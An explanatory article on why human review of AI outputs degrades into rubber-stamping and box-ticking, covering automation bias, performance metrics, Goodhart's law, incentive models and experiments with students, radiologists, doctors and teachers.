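# Human review of AI outputs: how performance measures turn checking into box-ticking

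## Human review of AI output: what reviewers do and how they are measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system produces before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the output, correct it or reject it. Radiologists check the areas that software marks as suspect on a scan, benefits officers check debts that a computer has calculated, and programmers check code that an AI agent has written. Organisations rely on human review where a machine's mistake could hurt someone, and some laws require it.

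The value of human review as a safeguard depends on how many of the machine's mistakes reviewers find, which is hard to measure. Counting how many items a reviewer checks in an hour, how often the reviewer agrees with the machine, or whether every box on the form is ticked is much easier. A reviewer whose pay or job depends on those counts can satisfy all of them without finding any mistakes.

### The reviewer's job

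*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In one example, software looks for bleeding on head scans, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist compares the result with the images, notices that it is wrong, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, and changes the report. A clinical safety officer in the same hospital may look for patterns in the software's mistakes over weeks. This is also oversight, but it can only prevent future harm, whereas the radiologist can stop this output from reaching the patient.

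Gaube and colleagues hope that reviewers will catch bad outputs and leave good ones alone, so that person and machine together do better than either would separately.

The usual argument for human review is that technical safeguards leave some risk, which somebody has to deal with. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies this reasoning to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) write in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that, under this article, the people in charge of such a system should understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calls human review a "load-bearing" premise of AI governance, because rules of this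 kind assume that reviewers can keep scrutinising what they approve, however much of it there is.

Organisations can have bad reasons for including a human reviewer. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns against using a human check to justify deploying a defective system or to deflect responsibility for its decisions. The EDPS calls human involvement "meaningful" only if it improves the decisions, rather than being a "symbolic gesture".

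### From control rooms to cockpits

Doubts about this arrangement are older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they think the operator is unreliable. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks and the job of monitoring the machine.

People are bad at watching for rare faults. Vigilance experiments showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. The operator's skill also fades, because the machine now does the work that used to maintain it. And if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, a person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, which Bainbridge called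 "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

The half-hour limit may not apply to a reviewer at a desk, who has to respond to each output in a queue, unlike an operator watching a quiet control panel. Some reviewers can also set a case aside and study it. But fading skill and rare faults are problems for reviewers at a desk too.

Bainbridge also described the opposite problem, in which people relied on the machine too little. At one automated plant she knew of, night-shift operators turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless a manager was there. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

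In the 1990s psychologists working with NASA gave a name to over-reliance of this kind. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), had pilots of computerised cockpits fly scenarios that gave them openings to rely wrongly on the automation. They described the bias as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". More plainly, automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or its silence, over other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error:

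- **Commission errors.** The person acts on a wrong suggestion. The software marks a shadow as a bleed, and the radiologist reports a bleed.
- **Omission errors.** The person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The software marks nothing, and the radiologist overlooks a bleed that is visible on the scan.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong recommendations. In a simulated flying task, 80 students kept a cursor on a moving target while responding to 100 events involving map points and gauges. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments never were. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average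 of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at a little over 81% when it was 94%. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit and doing a joystick task at the same time, so the exact rates are weak evidence about professionals. But the experiment shows that people can know a machine is fallible, even think it worse than it is, and still follow it against better evidence.

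### Rubber-stamping and checklist compliance

Automation bias concerns how much weight a person gives to the machine's output. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without examining them enough to find an error, which people may do for reasons unrelated to trust in the system.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under these conditions, advisers could routinely approve the algorithm's classifications even if they thought it worked badly.

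Repetition can have the same result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists decision fatigue separately from automation bias. Reviewers who face one approval request after another scrutinize them less and less, until they approve by reflex. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" sign-off with a review in which somebody questions the evidence and reasoning. According to the framework, reviews become ceremonial because reviewers are overloaded and the output is fluent.

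Reviewers can miss errors because they trust the software too much or because they have too little time, and the remedy depends on which problem an organisation has. A careful radiologist may spend ten minutes on a scan and still go wrong by giving the software's mark more weight than the image supports. Skitka's report considers whether people who make commission errors act before looking for other evidence, or see the evidence and discount it. More time would do little to help someone who discounts evidence they have already seen, but a benefits officer who distrusts the software completely and has five seconds per case mainly needs more time.

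*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. Citing earlier reviews, it reports that workload, time pressure and the difficulty of verifying an output all strengthen automation bias. A manager who shortens the time per item may therefore make reviewers both hastier and more prone to automation bias.

Checklist compliance means completing the recorded steps of a review without making the judgement those steps were meant to secure. It may take a lot of time. Bainbridge described it in the control room, where a classic way to keep operators attentive was to make them keep a log, but she wrote that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

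### Counting the errors that get through

A few rates are enough to describe what review does to a batch of outputs. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong before review. The *catch rate* is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flags. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly. Then:

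**errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Naito expresses the number of errors an institution observes as outputs × error rate × catch rate. Managers therefore can't tell from a low count alone whether the machine makes few errors or reviewers aren't checking.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 30 of them are wrong. Two people review the batch separately. One, the approver, spends five seconds on each output and accepts everything. The other, the checker, spends three minutes on each, catches 80% of the errors, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs.

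The approver is right about the 970 good outputs and wrong about the other 30, so the approver's accuracy is 97%. All 30 errors get through, as they would with no review. The checker catches 24 errors and lets six through, but also flags an average of 48.5 good outputs per batch (5% of 970). That makes 54.5 wrong decisions and an accuracy of 94.55%. The approver finishes in about 1.4 hours and the checker in 50. Anyone comparing the two on accuracy and speed would keep the approver.

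Good outputs outnumber bad ones by about 32 to one, so even with a low false alarm rate and a high catch rate, the checker wrongly rejects more good outputs than it catches bad ones. At these rates, checking improves accuracy only if the machine is wrong more than about 5.9% of the time. Comparing accuracy with and without checking therefore becomes more misleading as the machine improves.

None of this proves that the checker is worth the money. Each error caught comes with about two extra hours of work and two false alarms. That is a small burden if the error is a missed brain bleed, but an absurd one if it is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo. Whether to use the checker depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm and an hour of the reviewer's time. Accuracy doesn't measure these differences because it counts every wrong decision equally.

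Psychologists handle the problem with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how ready they are to raise the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people checking AI-assisted work. The measure of discrimination is

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. The checker's d′ is about 2.5. Now take a more suspicious reviewer, who catches 95% of errors but flags 40% of good outputs. Only one or two errors get through, which sounds better, but d′ drops to about 1.9 and someone has to deal with 388 needless flags. A reviewer who flags outputs at random has a d′ of zero, however many they flag.

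### What the usual measures leave out

Most organisations could not calculate d′ from their ordinary records, because they do not know which outputs were wrong, so they tend to use measures that are more readily available. The table shows how the approver and the checker score on five common ones, assuming that both fill in every form and that planted errors (known mistakes inserted into the work) are about as hard to find as real ones.

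| Measure | Approver | Checker | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (outputs reviewed per hour) | 720 | 20 | Whether the reviewer examined anything |
| Agreement with the machine | 100% | 92.75% | Whether the machine was right |
| Override rate | 0% | 7.25% | Whether the overrides were justified |
| Completed steps | 100% | 100% | Whether any judgement lay behind the ticks |
| Catch rate on planted errors | 0% | 80% | False alarms, and errors unlike the planted ones |

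Measuring throughput is useful because an office has to know how long its queue will take. Problems start with productivity targets that Gaube and colleagues describe as rewarding rapid acceptance of AI outputs over critical engagement with them.

Agreement can be measured against the machine, other reviewers or an answer key. When reviewers are compared with each other and most of them approve outputs without checking, the one who does check will disagree with the rest and seem to need retraining. An answer key is better because it compares reviewers' decisions with the correct ones. But if the key covers an ordinary batch, agreement with it is simply accuracy, and reviewers who approve without checking still score higher.

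An override rate near zero could equally mean that the machine is excellent or that the reviewer is inattentive. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rate is no more conclusive, and recommends that organisations combine such figures with reviews of individual cases. Someone who rejected 7.25% of the batch at random would match the checker's override rate but catch about two of the 30 errors.

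Auditors can verify completed steps most easily. Langer and colleagues give examples of what a checklist based on Article 14 might include: the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. An office could satisfy every item without anyone ever detecting an error. Langer and colleagues also describe an alternative, which is to test whether overseers find a system's faulty outputs while monitoring it for a set time. This is slower, more expensive and hard to transfer from one setting to another. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control after actual control has weakened.

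The catch rate on planted errors, a measure long used in airport security, comes closest to showing whether reviewers catch real errors. Used alone, however, it gives a score of 100% to a reviewer who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* says that a test that counts only the errors caught "rewards suspicion", and proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting false alarms as well. Bainbridge objected to artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the system.

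### Goodhart's law

Any of these numbers may be informative as long as little depends on it. In an office with no quota, the fastest reviewer may well be the most experienced. Once the office introduces a quota, the easiest way for reviewers to speed up is to check less carefully, so speed is no longer a sign of experience.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that any pattern observed in statistics will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". When people have to hit a number, they find ways to do it that don't improve what the number was supposed to indicate. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes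 from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* was about the auditing of British universities. The auditors examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. Auditors who check human review by counting completed forms are likewise examining the paperwork more than the reviewing.

Metric pressure is the effect on reviewers of being paid, ranked or disciplined by a number. It can make review less thorough even when nobody cheats. A conscientious reviewer with a target of 60 items an hour has one minute for each, so if a proper check takes three minutes, the reviewer will have to skip most of it. Review can also get worse without any reviewer changing their habits, because an employer who keeps the reviewers with the best figures will keep those who approve items without checking them and lose those who check.

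Naito cites evidence of this from patent offices. When a promotion leaves an examiner less time for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and the patents granted are less often valid. The applications come from people rather than a machine, but the examiner's task of finding reasons to reject them is close to a reviewer's.

Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that, from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. The targets were only one of several pressures on staff, and we can't tell from an account after the fact how they would have behaved without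 the targets. Laboratory experiments can give a better idea by assigning people the same task and varying what they are held accountable for.

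## What reviewers are held accountable for: two laboratory experiments

An employer who wants reviewers to be both fast and careful leaves them to decide how to trade speed against care. Economists have a standard model of that choice, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory by giving people the same task but holding them accountable for different parts of it.

### Paying for the measurable part of a job

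The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that incentive pay makes people work harder and, when a job has several parts, also directs their attention among those parts. Their example was a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

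In the model, a worker divides attention between two tasks, and the strain depends only on the total amount of attention. Workers will do a certain amount of work without extra pay, and up to that point they don't mind how they split their time, so they split it as the employer asks. Once the employer pays by results for one of the tasks, they do mind, because every minute spent on the other task costs them money.

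Suppose an office pays its reviewers per item and cannot measure how well they examine each one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, any piece rate above zero then moves all of a reviewer's attention to getting through items. They prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a flat wage. Their example was a builder renovating a house, whose finishing date anyone can check but whose attention to detail nobody can measure. The proof fits a reviewer whose only purpose is to find errors, but it fits less well where someone has to look at each item anyway and a quick decision is useful in itself.

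A milder version of the model lets the two kinds of effort compete only partly. The best piece rate for speed then has the same sign as

**B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)**

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on scrutiny. The fraction, which comes from the reviewer's cost of effort, is the amount of scrutiny the reviewer drops for each extra unit of effort on speed. If that is half a unit, and scrutiny is worth three times as much as speed, the sum is 1 − 1.5, which is negative, so the employer would do better not to pay for speed. If working faster made scrutiny easier, the fraction would be negative and paying for speed would improve both speed and scrutiny.

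Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two alternatives to the flat wage. An employer can monitor quality as well, which they say is common in factories that pay piece rates. Or the employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another.

The people in this model care only about money and effort. A radiologist who dreads missing a bleed may keep checking carefully even if it lowers her pay. The model shows which way a narrow reward pushes people, but experiments are needed to measure how far it moves real people.

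### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a simulated flying task like the one in Skitka's work for NASA. Students tracked a target with a joystick while an automated aid helped them with the map and gauges. The researchers told one group that they would be held accountable for their overall performance, and other groups for the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses, or how well they tracked the target. Another group was not held accountable for anything.

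Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Holding students accountable for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

The choice of measure could matter because of how the task was designed. In Skitka's NASA version, the joystick work never stopped and needed the most constant attention, while a gauge that strayed into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody reacted. Checking the aid meant looking away from the target to another part of the screen. That gave people judged on tracking a reason not to check, while people judged on speed could respond soonest by doing what the aid recommended. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This happens to experts too,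 and simple practice does not eliminate it.

This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's main point, that people put their effort into what they are judged on. It doesn't confirm their stronger prediction, which would require students judged on speed to do worse than students judged on nothing. The finding is only that speed accountability didn't help. Judging people on overall performance did work, which is encouraging because that standard covers everything they were supposed to do.

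Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed the omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and the commission errors to a mixture of failing to take in the contrary evidence and believing that the aid's judgement was better. Holding the students accountable for accuracy reduced both kinds of error, so they could have avoided at least some of them.

### Being told and feeling it

Other experiments on accountability are few and mostly small. In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

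The result was different with professionals. In the airline cockpit study that gave automation bias its definition, Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who felt accountable did tend to perform better. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an account of parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

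That is a correlation, which the researchers looked for after their planned comparison had failed. Careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. An experimenter's instruction may also have little effect on pilots because, unlike undergraduates, they are already used to answering for mistakes, and their careers depend on it.

Telling people that they are responsible may do even less. *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, distinguishes responsibility, the duty to do a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did. Participants checked the system's output more thoroughly when they received information about its errors, but not when they were reminded of their responsibility. Writing "the reviewer is responsible for the final decision" into an organisation's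 manual is much closer to the reminder than to the interview.

It is also unknown how long the effect of accountability lasts. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that earlier experiments were short and had a researcher with some authority in the room. He ran one without the researcher present. Of 40 people playing a simulation game with an automated partner, half expected an interview afterwards and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups still differed in how much they shared and how they scored, although Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. Reviewers work through a queue for months, usually with no experimenter nearby, and the effect may fade if they notice that nobody ever interviews them about their work.

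### The cost of flagging an error

The experiments so far held people accountable for their work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, instead varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI and whether accuracy earned a bonus. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for small paid tasks, to check ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. A typical screen stated that, according to the AI, a company's "Scope 3" emissions for 2020 were 533, and asked whether this was correct. (Scope 3 covers emissions along a company's value chain, other than those from its own operations or the electricity it buys.) In fact, the researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the mistakes on ones language models had made with such tables, so they knew which figures were wrong.

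They varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- whether people who flagged a figure also had to type in the correct one;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of people would get a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

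Seeing three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to how people treated the later ones. Requiring people to supply a correction made them flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

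The preprint's abstract is gloomier, saying that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. In the abstract of the journal version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck and colleagues dropped the phrase about engagement but again reported the extra missed errors without the fall in false alarms. The requirement made reviewers more reluctant to flag suggestions as wrong, and on these seven tables the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, but a reader of either abstract would probably assume that it made reviewers worse.

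The reluctance has at least two possible explanations. Some people may have approved a doubtful figure to save themselves the typing, which is a failure of review. Others may have looked for the correct value, found that the AI's figure was right, and withdrawn a mistaken objection, which is good reviewing. We can't tell from the fall in flags how common each was. Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge and correct the figures, so that whoever judges a figure has no extra work to avoid. That makes sense where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Where false alarms are expensive, an office might want to keep requiring reviewers to correct the figures they flag.

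Effort can sway even a reviewer who knows exactly how reliable the machine is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working it out takes effort. A person who weighs these up will accept the AI's answer whenever

**P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort / (reward + penalty)**

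Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and solving the problem takes effort equivalent to 4 points. Dividing that effort by the 20-point difference between a right and a wrong answer gives 0.2. Someone who would be right 90% of the time should then accept the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 70% chance of being right, even if their own answer would be more likely to be right. This doesn't require misplaced trust in the AI, because saving the effort is worth at least as much to the person as the improvement in accuracy. Raising the stakes narrows the gap between the two percentages, because the same effort is divided by a larger number.

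In this model, working the problem out takes effort whatever the reviewer concludes. A correction box, by contrast, adds work only for reviewers who decide that the machine is wrong, which gives them a reason to conclude that it is right. Workplaces often create the same incentive when an approval takes one click and a rejection needs a written explanation.

### Which errors people caught

Accuracy in Beck and colleagues' experiment varied widely around the average, depending on the type of error. The figures people checked could be wrong in several ways, and one especially hard table contained a correct figure.

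| What the reviewer had to notice | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A number taken from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |
| A correct number that took specialist knowledge to recognise | 21% |

A reviewer can catch a wrong digit by comparing the figure with the table. A value from the wrong cell takes a little more care, because the number does appear in the table, but under another heading. In both cases the reviewer has to find the right place and see whether the numbers match. To apply the rules shown at the bottom of every screen, however, a reviewer had to work out what the number in the table measured. The rules required, among other things, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount rather than a percentage.

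This resembles checklist compliance. A reviewer can look up the cell, confirm that the numbers match and click "correct" without considering whether the number is the right kind of number. The record looks the same whether or not the reviewer considered this. If an office tested its reviewers by planting only digit errors, it would find a catch rate of about 82% and would not learn that most of them missed errors of meaning.

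But the low score may show only that the task was hard. The best evidence for this is the last row of the table, which concerns a report by BlackBerry, the phone and software company. To see that the AI's figure was right, people had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based method uses the company's contracts for buying power. Anyone who approved figures without thinking would have got this item right. Nearly four in five people objected to the correct figure, so they were evidently trying to judge it but didn't know how.

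The timings fit this explanation too. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged it correctly, and about as long on correct figures as on wrong ones. Beck and colleagues think most people were already making a considerable effort. They report that some participants wrote to say they were enjoying the work, and that answers varied from table to table in a way that mindless clicking would not produce.

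Both explanations can be partly true. Reviewers who don't understand a rule can do little but match numbers, so they may check without judgement even when they aren't lazy. They would need training or replacing, and more pressure wouldn't help. The evidence for the 31% is also thin. Beck and colleagues mention two tables on which accuracy was exceptionally low, BlackBerry's and one from the airline JetBlue, so the figure for rule-based errors apparently comes from the JetBlue table alone. Another table might have given a quite different figure.

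Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that read the tables without a suggestion from an AI. Such a group would have helped to show whether the suggestion or the difficulty of the task caused the errors. The suggestion would be the cause if unaided people had extracted the right figures much more often, and the difficulty if they had done just as badly.

### Whether money helps

The bonus made no clear difference to accuracy, missed errors or false alarms. However, the bonus was small. A person with an average chance of finishing in the top 10% could expect 7.5 pence from it, which was less than 4% of the fee. Anyone who thought they had no chance of winning had no reason to try harder. The task also ended after ten tables, too soon for boredom to set in, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. An employee who could lose their job over a workplace target is under a different kind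 of pressure.

In other experiments money did help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports several studies in which financial stakes made people more willing to override an AI's advice, so they were right more often when the advice was available. But the stakes did not fully undo the effect in the title, and people with AI advice still admitted ignorance less often than people without it.

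Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses that rewarded thinking for oneself. They asked 180 people to identify 30 distorted photographs, and for each one a person could accept the AI's answer or solve it independently. All three groups could earn at most £1.80:

- One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, however they reached it.
- Another earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 pence more if they had solved it themselves.
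- The last group also earned 3 pence for a correct answer, but could earn a further 6 pence for solving it themselves only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of person and machine. The bonus on every photograph led people to chase the extra payment at the expense of accuracy. It rewarded independent work even where the AI was likely to be better, and even when the independent answer matched the AI's. An office that rewarded reviewers for each override could expect the same problem.

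These results are less contradictory than they look. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on paid online work, which found that performance pay improved quality only in tasks where extra effort could make a difference. A student in the flying task could avoid an error by glancing at a gauge, so having a reason to look was enough. Beck's participants needed to know how companies account for electricity, which a bonus could not teach them. The payments also differed in size and design. A direct test would vary both the difficulty of the errors and the reward in the same experiment, which no experiment here did.

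### Sceptical reviewers

People's attitude to AI was the best predictor of their performance in *Bias in the Loop*. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. They also objected to more of the correct figures. The researchers didn't assign attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

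Their advantage also depended on the number of errors. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so a person who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57%, while a person who approved all seven would have scored 43%. In the batch of 1,000 outputs that the approver and the checker reviewed, only 30 were wrong. A habit of suspicion could easily lower a reviewer's accuracy there, because the reviewer might reject many of the 970 correct outputs. The sceptics would presumably still catch more errors, which may be what matters. But if an employer hired sceptics because of this experiment and then ranked them by accuracy, they might rank lower than the employer expected.

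On her website, Stephanie Eckman sums up the paper by Beck and colleagues in stronger terms: "who does the reviewing matters more than how the AI performs". The experiment can't support that claim, because it varied the AI's performance only on the first three tables, and everyone saw the same mixture of right and wrong figures afterwards. To compare the reviewer's effect with the AI's, the researchers would have had to vary the error rate across the whole task.

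## Doctors, teachers and data analysts shown a wrong or one-sided machine answer

Most participants in the experiments on accountability and effort were students or online workers, and some of their mistakes came from not knowing the subject. A hospital or school might expect its staff to do better. Researchers have tested this with doctors, teachers and data analysts, none of whom had a quota to meet, by showing them machine answers that were deliberately wrong or slanted.

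### Mammograms with the wrong suggestion

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. A computer suggested a category for each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and the researchers had made some suggestions wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, gives the results. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and inexperienced ones 19.8%.

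Experience therefore helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the computer was. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 27 radiologists were spread over three levels of experience, which made each group small. The percentages also compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. If the right suggestions raised the radiologists' scores, unaided radiologists would have scored below 80%, and the wrong suggestions caused only part of the drop.

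The Transmitter describes another experiment, in which fifty professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. It was the six most skilled readers who missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the software. Perhaps they would have found those cancers alone but felt reassured when the software marked nothing. That would be an omission error, but six readers are too few to settle the question.

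AI can still improve breast screening overall. Sánchez (2026), reviewing the medical evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, in which two people read each scan. The two methods were equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. But radiologists can do better with AI on average and still do badly on the cases where it is wrong. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know how they do on those cases.

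### Heart sounds and a failing system

Reviewers are also supposed to notice if a system that has worked for months breaks down. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a breakdown for 48 participants. These were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more senior doctors, though the researchers call them all physicians.

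Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and could replay each one as often as they liked. An AI system suggested an answer for every recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its suggestions by hand to make them less accurate over time. The suggestions were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

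Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Every suggestion in the last ten was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Half of the participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not change significantly from beginning to end, so the participants had not become worse at listening. After the first ten recordings, the unaided answers were also better than the final ones. The mismatched pictures are an unlikely cause of the drop, because participants saw the same pictures when they answered unaided.

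Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, so participants were on average still neutral about a system that was now wrong every time. Accounting for their work experience did not change the conclusions.

The participants had some reason to defer to the system, given what they had heard about it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI will be right in almost nine out of ten of those cases, so a doctor who believes the 96% figure should usually defer. Once the AI is always wrong, the same doctor will disagree with it on 75% of recordings. The best clue to the breakdown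 was therefore how often they disagreed, which participants had to track while concentrating on the next heart sound. The procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe included no feedback on who had been right.

Real systems seldom go from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be harder to spot. But doctors in a clinic know more about the patient than they could learn from a recording.

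### Scores that teachers could check against a list

Reading mammograms and listening to hearts are difficult, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion may be deferring to the machine or may be unable to tell that it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a much easier task. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already scored 5 out of 10. A list under the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so a teacher could work out the fair score by counting.

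The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the given score of 5 came from a colleague, and told the others that it came from an algorithm. They also randomly varied the number of correct answers. Some teachers saw four, which made the fair score 8 and the 5 too harsh. Others saw one, which made the fair score 2 and the 5 too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one, which was three points for anyone who kept the 5.

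| Given score | Fair score | Average distance from fair score, "colleague" label | Average distance from fair score, "algorithm" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an algorithm had given it. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put it at 0.30 points, the 22% reported in their abstract. Both figures are small beside the 1.38 points by which teachers missed the fair score even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh one. Teachers stayed close to the existing score whatever its source, so most of their failure to correct harsh scores had nothing to do with AI.

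When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out, on its own, an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh scores. Teachers also ended up further from the fair score when the given score was lenient than when it was harsh, whoever they thought had awarded it. The headline of Monash University's press release about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, therefore fits only the results for harsh scores.

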